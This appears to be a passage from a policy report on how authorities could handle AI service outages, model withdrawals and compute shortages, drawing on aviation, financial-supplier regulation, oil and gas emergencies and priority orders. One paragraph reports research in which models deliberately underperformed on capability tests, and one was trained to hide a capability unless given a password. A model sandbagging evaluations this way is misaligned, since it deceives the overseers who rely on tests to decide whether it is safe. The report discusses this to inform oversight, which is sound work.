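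The March 2019 order, like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, gave no end date. But aviation already had a procedure for deciding what repairs were necessary and who would check them. The FAA had used it in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and required operators to modify the batteries before flying again. In both cases, regulators needed enough evidence to judge the repair before the aircraft returned to service, but they did not need a finished accident investigation.

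### When an order should cover every copy

The 737 MAX grounding covered every aircraft of the type because they shared a design. Copies of an AI model share weights, so a weakness in one copy is likely to exist in the others. This is a good reason to check them all, but the danger also depends on their safeguards and on which tools each company has connected to the model. An agent that can pay suppliers may need to be stopped immediately, while a copy of the same model that only corrects spelling does not.

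An order covering different models would need stronger evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI authority that halted every developer's models because one had failed could face the same objection and cause losses that outlasted the order.

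Developers can repair a model on their own servers more easily than an airline can repair its fleet. In 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added restrictions and driver warnings, without taking any of them off the road. A developer could similarly disable one dangerous capability for all its users at once, if it had already built a way to do so.

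The comparison with aircraft does not hold for copies of an AI model outside the developer's control. A grounded airliner cannot be copied, and airports and air-traffic controllers would notice if it took off. Even if a regulator set a sound restart condition for the official service, people who had downloaded the model's weights could keep running the faulty version.

Proving that a repair works is also harder for AI than for aircraft, because a model can hide its abilities during a test. Perez cites research in which models deliberately performed badly in tests of their abilities. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless someone gave it a password. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than a successful test flight, though the research doesn't show that deployed models commonly hide dangerous abilities. An authority might first allow a model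 back with limited permissions and watch how it behaves in use.

### Supervising the suppliers that banks share

Financial regulators in the EU and UK have started to supervise important technology suppliers before an emergency. HM Treasury (2024) says the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored banks' reliance on a few cloud providers since 2018. By 2021 the committee had concluded that this growing reliance could increase financial stability risks unless regulators directly oversaw the providers' resilience.

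Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three European supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers to financial firms. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how they chose the suppliers. They first collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, then assessed how many important functions depended on each supplier and how easily another could replace it. Suppliers could respond before the authorities made a final decision.

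The authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The number was still 19 after the UK made its own designations in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

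The UK's first four designations came into force on 13 July 2026. They cover the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Lewis Silkin expects more designations to follow (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | The three European authorities, with staff from national regulators | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, acting jointly |
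| What suppliers must do | Manage technology risks, provide reports and allow inspections | Test their resilience, assess themselves and report major incidents |
| Measures that can interrupt a service | National regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of it | Regulators can bar a supplier that breaks their rules from serving financial firms |

Neither regime was built to switch off a dangerous AI system. Under DORA, the European supervisors can make recommendations to a supplier. If the supplier does not address the risks, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service until it does. This amounts to a restart condition, but the supplier can keep serving hospitals, airlines and other customers outside finance. British oversight similarly covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, according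 to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

These regimes are valuable to an AI authority mainly for the knowledge they produce. Registers of contracts can show that twenty banks depend on the same supplier, which no single bank could discover from its own records. Inspectors can also check whether fallbacks work before anyone needs them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of EU supervisors at only about 30, or fewer than two for each designated supplier.

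Regulators may still miss companies further up the supply chain. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) notes that a global technology outage occurred on the day the EU published its list. The law firm suggests that regulators could examine suppliers' suppliers through the subcontracting arrangements of the companies they already oversee.

AI adds to this difficulty because a bank may depend on a model but have no contract with its developer. For example, a bank might buy fraud-detection software from a small firm that sends the transactions to OpenAI's model. The bank's register would list the small firm, but it would list OpenAI only if someone had traced the subcontract. None of the four British designations covers OpenAI or Anthropic, although a parliamentary committee urged the Treasury in January 2026 to designate the major AI and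 cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

Even a complete list of developers would miss some shared risks. If many banks downloaded the same open-weight model and ran it on their own machines, a flaw in the model could affect them all without their sharing a supplier that regulators could inspect. The registers would have to record which models banks use as well as which companies they pay.

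## What could cut off the supply of AI services?

A bank that knows which models it uses still has to plan for losing access to them. The plan depends on how quickly a disruption starts and how long it lasts, since a fallback that works for an hour may be useless in a disruption that lasts a year.

| Duration | Causes | Who notices first | What can substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Software faults, cloud outages, most cyberattacks | Users and the provider's engineers | Another data centre, another company's model, or people doing the work by hand |
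| Weeks | Damaged buildings, loss of power or cooling, orders to withdraw a model | The operator of the building, or the company that receives the order | Spare capacity elsewhere, or an older model |
| Months to years | Shortages of chips, memory or grid equipment | Buyers, when deliveries are late or prices rise | Older chips, smaller models, and postponing less urgent work |

A disruption can last much longer than others of its type. Engineers may recover from a cyberattack in hours if it only blocks access, but rebuilding could take weeks if the attackers destroy data. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications operators, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI data centres.

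### Small faults that spread

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one, the software went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never had to read it.

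CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes (calculated from the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that were already crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them, so a faulty one should reach fewer machines before somebody notices.

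The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 shows how a fault can keep causing trouble after engineers have fixed it. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database in northern Virginia on which many other AWS services depend. They normally look up its address in the domain name system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program drew up lists of addresses and another installed them, with three copies of the second program running for safety. One copy was running unusually slowly and installed an old list over a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database's entry blank.

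Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many that its attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal.

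Servers that were already running stayed up throughout. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, but anyone who needed to start new servers in Virginia had trouble for much of the day. For almost three hours, customers also could not open or update support cases. An emergency authority would therefore need a way for affected hospitals to contact it without going through the cloud operator's support desk.

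### AI outages in 2026

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's programming interface got errors during an outage that lasted almost seven hours. In its published account, OpenAI traces the outage to an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI moved traffic away from that region, and the provider reversed the change. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with requests, then came on in additional regions and dropped traffic there, prolonging the outage by about three hours.

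Two days later OpenAI itself caused a shorter outage with a faulty configuration. Engineers reversed it within an hour, but about an hour and a half later an automatic system reinstalled it because of a bug in the tool that should have prevented this, according to OpenAI. Earlier, in June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of the company's processors from the network, and about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, by OpenAI's figures.

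The AI outage that drew the most complaints this year occurred on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Such outages are common, but all three services rarely fail at once, as Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The website Downdetector collected more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its largest total for the service in over a year (International Business Times, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*). That total counts only reports from people who chose to complain, so it does not measure how many users lost service or how badly they were affected.

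| Company | Timing, Pacific time | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:23 to 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 7:43 to 8:17 am, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

The companies' statements come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), except the time of Anthropic's first report, which is in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The three big cloud operators reported no downtime, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, said its services were working normally.

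The Claude and Grok outages may still have had a common cause. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" that morning. But Anthropic also rents capacity from other companies, and its public explanation did not mention Memphis.

ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect with the other two. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT began to fail 80 minutes after Claude, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, which could have happened without the other outages. Xinhua notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a shared cause.

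Smaller failures are common. The monitoring service IsDown counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October. Only one was major, and the median length was just under two hours (International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*). Another monitor, Pulsetic, counted more than 100 incidents involving ChatGPT between mid-August and mid-November (International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*). Many of these incidents affected a single feature, such as file uploads, so neither count can be used to calculate the percentage of time the whole service was down.

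### Why a second provider may fail too

Most advice on outages recommends having a second provider. How much protection this gives depends on what the two providers share.

Take two invented AI providers, each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, a failure at one makes a failure at the other no more likely. Both are then down for 1% of 1% of the time:

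0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is about 53 minutes a year.

Now put both providers in the same cloud region, and let the region fail 0.6% of the time. Each provider is still down 1% of the time in total, but most of its downtime now comes from the region. Write *r* for the share of time the region is down, and *q* for the chance that a provider is down for its own reasons while the region is working. Then

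both down = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*²

If *r* is 0.006, *q* must be about 0.004 to keep each provider's total downtime at 1%. Both are then down about 0.6% of the time, or 53 hours a year. A hospital that bought the second service would see the same 99% reliability from each provider as before, but would lose both about sixty times as often.

This is a common-mode failure, and the hospital could not detect the risk from either provider's record alone. It would have to know where both providers run their services and whether they share networks, login systems or software. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies but still had problems on 3 September, which its developer blamed on the failures of Claude and Grok.

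Sometimes the best fallback is another route to the same model. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside networking company cut many users off from OpenAI's websites for about three hours. OpenAI said its iPhone and Android apps and its programming interface kept working.

### Losing a building, or a model, for weeks

Rebuilding a burnt-out server hall takes longer than reversing a bad configuration, which engineers can do in an hour. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

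Less dramatic damage, such as a cyberattack on a water utility, could have the same effect. A medium-sized data centre uses about 300,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and a cooling failure can destroy equipment. The water often comes from small municipal utilities with few IT staff. In November 2023 attackers linked to Iran broke into a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forcing a switch to manual operation. No data centre failed as a result, but an attack on a similar utility might shut one down.

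After damage of this kind, the operator knows first, and customers find out when their programs stop. Customers can move to another site if it has room and already holds a copy of their data. Fully duplicating power, cooling and processors costs far more than most customers will pay, and a second building next door would not survive a regional disaster. American law does not treat AI data centres as a critical-infrastructure sector of their own, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. The American Security Project wants Congress to create that sector, along with a body to coordinate power, water and data.

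An order to withdraw a model can interrupt service for as long as a repair would, as the 19-day loss of Fable 5 showed.

### Chips, memory and power

A shortage can last for years without becoming an emergency. In a market shortage, buyers pay more, wait longer or give up capacity they had hoped to add. The shortage becomes an emergency when an essential service that already relies on AI is losing access to it, or is about to, and cannot find a substitute in time.

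Advanced chip production is the most concentrated link in the supply chain. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors in Taiwan and also dominates advanced packaging. Plants in other countries are only a partial substitute. In October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer for its Blackwell AI processors from TSMC's Arizona factory, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's factories can recover quickly from some shocks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. A blockade or war could stop deliveries for much longer, and factory repairs would not end the disruption.

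Even then, the processors already in data centres would keep running. If a cloud operator had 100,000 of them and 5% failed each year without being replaced, it would have 95,000 after one year and 90,250 after two. If demand grew by 40% a year, the operator would need 196,000 by the end of the second year. About nine-tenths of the shortfall would come from growth in demand, and the rest from broken processors. In principle, the operator could keep serving every hospital that depended on it at the start by turning away new customers. Without an order, it might not do so, because a new customer might pay more.

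Memory is a second bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. It takes up about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for the memory used in phones and laptops. In October 2025 SK Hynix said customers had already taken up its entire output for 2026. Two months later Micron told investors it expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. New factories take years to build, so higher prices cannot bring much extra supply quickly.

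These statements describe a severe market shortage, but they come from sellers who benefit from high prices, and they do not show that any existing AI service has lost capacity. A developer can often put off an expansion or serve a smaller model that needs less memory. A hospital would face an emergency only if its provider could no longer run the service the hospital already uses.

Electricity limits construction in much the same way. In May 2026 an estimated 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled, according to American Security Project, which identifies power supply as the main constraint. The think tank is campaigning for faster permits and at least $500 billion in additional investment, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Stalled projects don't interrupt existing services, but a grid equipment failure at a running data centre could. Buyers of large transformers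 commonly wait two years or more, so if a site lost its main transformer and no spare was available, its customers could wait just as long for service to return.

Slow shortages also make sudden outages worse by using up spare capacity. A developer that runs a model in two equal data centres, each 45% busy, can lose one and run the other at 90%. If demand pushes both to 60% while the chips for a third site are late, neither can cover for the other, because it would have to run at 120%. Buyers notice late deliveries and rising prices months in advance, but the loss of spare capacity is harder to see because AI companies rarely publish how busy their processors are.

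### Who depends on a few models?

Figures on AI use in essential services measure adoption more than dependence. American Security Project reports that 60% of US critical-infrastructure operators have adopted AI and that more than 90% of federal workers use it or plan to. It also counts more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses, in which AI output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. These uses come closest to dependence, but the count does not show how many of them run on the same model, or whether staff could take over the decisions if the model failed.

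Some evidence suggests that many hospitals could depend on the same AI suppliers. Epic, whose record system is the most widely used in American hospitals, announced in 2023 that it would build OpenAI's models into its software through Microsoft's cloud. A fault at OpenAI or Microsoft could therefore interrupt the same feature at many hospitals. The records might stay available, and a doctor who had lost an automatic summary could still read the notes. CrowdStrike's update did more damage than losing such a feature would, because it disabled whole computers.

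There is less evidence about utilities. The 60% figure combines many kinds of operator and does not distinguish a power company that uses AI to draft letters from one that uses it to run equipment. Cyber-defenders gave the clearest sign of depending on particular models when they asked in June for Anthropic's models to be restored, though their letter included no measurement of how much their work had slowed.

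The largest gap in the data is how long hospitals, utilities and government offices take to move an AI task to another model. Nobody appears to have published timed tests. A programmer can redirect requests in minutes if the organisation already has an account with a second provider, but checking the results takes longer because a different model can answer the same instructions differently. A hospital would also have to agree terms for handling patient data and move any documents stored with the first provider.

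A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company that sells data-security products, found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time (ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Kiteworks asked about stopping agents rather than replacing them, but an organisation that has never tried stopping its agent has probably not tried working without it.

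Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller organisations may be more vulnerable because they are likely to depend on the same few models, while large companies can afford a wider range. This is a supplier's opinion, given without figures, but the reasoning is plausible. He advises organisations to list the models behind their most important work, the providers they rely on, and the data and systems connected to them.

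Such a list would not show how long people could cope. If a clinic's AI program for writing up consultations stopped working, doctors could easily type their own notes for an hour. After a day they might be seeing fewer patients, and after a month the clinic might need more staff, particularly if it had cut typists when it bought the program. The clinic could learn most of this by turning the program off for an afternoon and counting how many patients its doctors still saw.

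## How could scarce computing capacity be shared in an emergency?

A clinic that has tried an afternoon without its AI program knows roughly what it would lose in an outage. In a wider shortage, someone would also have to weigh that loss against everyone else's. In emergencies, governments have shared out oil, gas and industrial goods by holding reserves, protecting certain customers, putting urgent orders first, and requiring users to keep a fallback.

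### Oil reserves and the release of 2026

Oil-consuming countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 after an oil crisis. Each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports (imports minus exports). The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that a government may own the stocks itself, set up an agency to hold them, or require oil companies to hold a minimum. When supply fails, the IEA's staff estimate the loss and the spare production that could replace it. If the members agree to a collective release, each contributes in proportion to its oil consumption.

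The sixth and largest release began in March 2026, after war in the Middle East had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait in 2025, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*, so the release equalled about 20 days of normal traffic.

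The oil came out slowly. The United States expected to take about 120 days to deliver its 172 million barrels (Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026)), or 1.4 million barrels a day. By 6 November the members had released 349 million barrels (Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*), an average of about 1.5 million barrels a day since the decision.

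The release could replace only part of the oil supply lost through the strait. North Sea crude still reached $136 a barrel in early October, then fell to about $93 as Gulf exports recovered (The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026*). European diesel remained about 77% more expensive than before the war. Refineries had become the bottleneck for diesel, so extra crude did little to ease the diesel shortage. A compute reserve could similarly do little to help if it held processors when the shortage was of electricity.

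The reserve also attracted political pressure. Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* ("Who will refill the oil reserves?") reports that the Trump administration wanted lower fuel prices before the November midterm elections. Under that pressure, the G7 countries agreed in October to release up to 100 million barrels, though analysts at JP Morgan thought the deal mostly sped up deliveries already promised. The IEA says its system is unsuitable for controlling prices. By mid-October the American reserve had fallen to 282.7 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, leaving less for the next emergency. The members still planned to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February, although the IEA now expected supply to exceed demand. Whoever controlled a public compute reserve might face similar demands whenever AI services became expensive.

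### Protected customers in a gas crisis

The EU's gas supply regulation of 2017 settles in advance who keeps gas in a shortage. Households are always "protected customers". A country may add small and medium-sized firms and essential social services such as hospitals, if these additions account for no more than 20% of its annual gas consumption. Gas suppliers must be able to serve protected customers through severe conditions, such as 30 days of demand so high that it occurs only once in 20 years.

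The regulation has three crisis levels:

| Level | When a government declares it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Reliable information suggests that supply is likely to deteriorate significantly | Closer monitoring, while the market works normally |
| Alert | Supply has deteriorated significantly, but the market can still cope | Market measures, such as drawing on storage or buying gas elsewhere |
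| Emergency | Market measures are no longer enough | Rationing, with protected customers served first |

Germany declared an early warning on 30 March 2022. It moved to the alert level on 23 June, after Russia had cut flows through the Nord Stream pipeline to about 40% of capacity. The pipeline stopped delivering gas at the end of August, but Germany never had to declare an emergency or ration gas. Its gas consumption in 2022 was about 14% below the average of the previous four years.

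It is hard to say how much of this the alert achieved, because high prices, mild weather and new sources of imports all helped. To fill its storage sites before the winter, Germany financed gas purchases when prices were near their record high, and the extra demand probably raised them further.

The 20% limit would be worth copying for compute. Any business can argue that it is essential, and a government under pressure could protect so many that protection meant little. The order of the levels is also useful. Under the regulation, officials must find that ordinary buying and selling can no longer meet demand before they ration, so high prices alone do not justify rationing.

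### Orders that go to the front of the queue

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put a priority rating on a contract for goods or services that national defence requires. The act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A company must generally accept a rated order and fill it before other work if it could not otherwise deliver on time. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over unrated orders.

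Suppose a factory owes 40 servers on a DX order, 60 on a DO order and 100 to a bank, but can make only 80 this month. It delivers 40 servers on the DX order, 40 on the DO order and none to the bank. The act protects the factory if the bank sues it for the delay.

In April 2020, General Motors took on a rated contract worth $489 million to make 30,000 ventilators for Covid-19 patients. It finished around the start of September, which was fast for a car company. But by then the feared shortage had not occurred, and the government was cancelling other ventilator contracts.

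Ratings for Covid-19 vaccines had a clearer side effect. Suppliers had to fill vaccine makers' orders for filters and other supplies first, so manufacturers of other medicines had to wait. In June 2021 the government removed the ratings from three vaccines that were not yet in use in the United States, which let suppliers decide whose orders to fill first. A priority order can put a scarce product to better use, but until production grows, giving more to one customer leaves less for others.

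An American official could try to use a rating to make a cloud operator serve a hospital before an advertising agency, though there seems to be no precedent for this. Existing proposals focus on building capacity. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) suggested using the act to buy processors for a public cloud. The American Security Project favours a bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the act's powers to designated AI infrastructure projects. Such measures might ease a shortage that lasted years, but they would be too slow for an outage.

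The EU has a similar power over chips. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0, would replace the Chips Act of 2023 but keep its definition of a crisis almost word for word. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) explains that, under this definition, serious disruption must be causing significant shortages, and the shortages must be preventing the supply or repair of essential products to an extent that seriously harms critical sectors, such as health or energy.

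The Commission would have to show "concrete and reliable evidence" of this before asking the Council, which represents the member states, to activate the crisis stage. The Council would decide by qualified majority, and the crisis stage could initially last up to 12 months. The Commission could then demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of member states, and issue priority-rated orders.

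These orders could go only to companies that have a special status under the act or have accepted the duty in return for public support. A company could refuse if it was technically unable to comply or if the cost threatened its survival. Otherwise, refusing could cost it up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. To benefit, customers would have to belong to or supply a critical sector and have been unable to avert the shortage themselves. This last condition is sensible because it gives a hospital a reason to prepare before it asks for help.

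The main change from the 2023 act is that the emergency powers would cover the whole supply chain, not just production plants. Some manufacturers would also have to join an industry-run platform that maps the supply chain and tests how well the chain would withstand a shock.

The EU does not appear to have activated the crisis stage, even when a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese authorities over the chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies, so there are no results to assess yet. Freshfields suggests that a severe disruption at the leading maker of advanced chips, with about 90% of world production, could arguably meet the test for activating it. But the EU produces less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. Few European plants would therefore have the machinery to fill an order in the crisis that most clearly justified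 one.

### Why compute cannot be stored like oil

Governments can store oil for years, but they can't store unused processor time. They can store the processors themselves, but these lose value as faster ones appear.

A hypothetical reserve of 10,000 processors at $40,000 each would cost $400 million. If the processors are worth nothing after five years, the reserve loses an average of $80 million a year, even if nobody switches it on. If emergencies fill ten days a year, each of those days costs $8 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

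Buying processors for a reserve would also make a current shortage slightly worse. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the production of AI chips is replacing electricity as the main limit on companies that want more compute. A reserve is best filled when chips are plentiful, but people are then least willing to pay for one.

Compute is also harder to substitute than oil. Refineries work best with certain kinds of crude, but many can adapt to others. Software written for Nvidia's processors may need extensive changes before it runs well on Google's. A reserve would also need a copy of the model, the developer's permission to run it, and the customer's documents and login system.

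For these reasons, "reserve" can mean three quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Cost while unused | Time needed to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of processors owned by the government | Very high | Minutes if the machines are running with the model loaded, weeks if they are in boxes | The processors age |
| Standby capacity under contract | A fee to the operator | Hours or days, depending on preparation | The operator may have no idle machines |
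| Right to interrupt training runs | A discount, or compensation after an interruption | Minutes or hours | It delays research, and the machines may not suit the emergency work |

The model for contracted standby is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines agree to lend aircraft to the military. In August 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines during the evacuation of Afghanistan. It was only the third activation in about 70 years, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Airliners flew more than 420 flights to support the operation, carrying passengers between safer places outside Kabul so that military crews were free to fly into the city. The arrangement meant the government did not have to keep 18 airliners idle for decades in case of an emergency.

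A cloud operator could find it harder to keep a promise of standby capacity. According to American Security Project, only 1% of data-centre capacity is available. With so little to spare, a standby contract is mostly a right to displace another customer, and the operator should agree in advance which customer that will be.

Training is the obvious work to interrupt in an emergency, because developers regularly save a model's progress so that they can resume after a fault. If a developer saves every 30 minutes, a sudden interruption sets training back by at most 30 minutes, plus the time the machines spend on the emergency. Cloud operators already sell interruptible capacity at a large discount. Amazon, for example, gives these customers two minutes' warning before it takes the machines back.

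Interrupting a training run could therefore release many processors without harming any patient or bank customer. But it would not help if the training cluster was in the building that had lost power. Operators would also have to test beforehand whether the cluster could run the hospital's model and connect well enough to the model's users.

Universities could use a government stock of processors in normal times, on the understanding that the government would take them back in an emergency. That would recover much of the cost, but the universities would bear some of the disruption when it did.

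### Proposals for a public compute reserve

The United States has come closest to using such a reserve. In March 2020 the White House brought companies, universities and national laboratories together in the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium, which lent supercomputers and experts to researchers studying the disease. It grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Scientists got access much faster than through normal applications, but it is hard to tell how many treatments resulted.

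The consortium also took staff and machines away from other work. The consequences officials identified included delays to other science and engineering projects, according to OODA Loop, a technology analysis site. Because the computers were already in use, the consortium was closer to a scheme for interrupting existing work than to a stockpile of spare capacity.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (October 2021) proposed a permanent version. A pilot office now includes the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, among others. It aims to arrange access rules, expertise and standby resources before a crisis, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The office produced a report on a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and held a workshop in March 2025. It is still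 a long way from having machines ready, and describes its task as envisioning a route to rapid access.

AI has since brought in supporters with different purposes. In a May 2026 letter, OpenAI asked Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of processors, buildings, energy and technicians under government control. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, compared it with the petroleum reserve while acknowledging differences. He cited Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run an OpenAI model for security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. The government may well need such machines, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in them, since they would run models like its own. The letter also describes computing capacity that the government would use every day, rather than a reserve for hospitals that lose their service.

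*The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (Carroll, 2026) argues against stockpiling. Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, worries that the military would waste money on idle data centres and compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips. She proposes that the armed forces sign contracts like those of the air fleet and use commercial processors in a crisis. SCSP, a think tank that works on AI and national security, has promoted a similar "Strategic Compute Reserve", for which officials would negotiate access and certify the data centres in peacetime.

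Carroll's argument about cost is strong, and it applies even more to civilian emergencies, which need less secrecy. She acknowledges that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centres, and that the software separating secret work from other customers' work is not foolproof. A civilian scheme would mainly have to protect patient records and similar data, which commercial clouds already hold.

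If officials signed military contracts first, though, a war could leave civilian services worse off, because the armed forces would claim the same data centres that hospitals were counting on. None of these proposals explains how to divide the machines between military and civilian users.

### Fallbacks that use less compute

Fallbacks reduce how much compute an authority has to share out, and some existing rules require them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. US rules for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified work require providers to maintain backup capacity, but American Security Project notes that these rules do not cover commercial AI data centres. The EU AI Act makes backup plans optional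 for the makers of high-risk systems, who may use them to make those systems robust.

A useful duty would specify how long the fallback must last. In May 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals. Staff went back to paper, and the chain took more than a month to restore its electronic records. Most care continued, but some hospitals diverted ambulances, and doctors and nurses described lost test results and mistakes with medicines.

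The best fallback also depends on what has failed. If one provider has an outage, customers can switch to a second provider's model, as long as the two don't share the component that broke. In a general shortage, the second provider is short of capacity too, so only a fallback that uses less compute helps.

Users can free up computing capacity by switching to an older or smaller model, which is often good enough. Suppose a hospital's usual model needs four processors to summarise the day's records, and an older model needs only one. Switching frees three processors, though the doctors get plainer summaries. IEA members can respond to an oil shortage in a similar way. Besides releasing stocks, they may temporarily relax fuel standards or switch power stations to natural gas.

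A developer can keep an older model available cheaply by storing only its weights, but loading them onto processors takes time, and a hospital has to know that the older model's answers are good enough. A duty to keep an older model should therefore include regular tests on real tasks. The hospital could also keep a small open-weight model on its own machines, which would still work during a cloud outage or after an order withdrawing the main model, but the hospital would need staff who could maintain it.

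### Dividing 60 units among users of 100

Suppose a country's AI services normally use 100 units of compute, and a disaster leaves only 60. An authority has grouped the users into five priority tiers and serves them in order.

| Tier | Normal use | Share of the 60 with honest requests | Share if the first tier asks for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical services | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Government and cyber-defence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
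| Business continuity | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| Consumer use | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 15 | 0 | 0 |

If users request only what they need, the first three tiers need exactly the 60 units available and keep their full service. People cannot use chatbots for homework, and developers postpone their new models. Now suppose life-critical users such as hospitals want a safety margin and request 30 units, twice what they need. The authority serves them first, and business continuity falls from 35 units to 20, a loss of 43%. This might disrupt payroll systems and food deliveries.

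Even honest hospital managers may request more computing capacity than they need, because asking for too little may endanger patients, while the hospital loses nothing by asking for too much. If every manager adds a cautious margin, the tier's total request can easily double.

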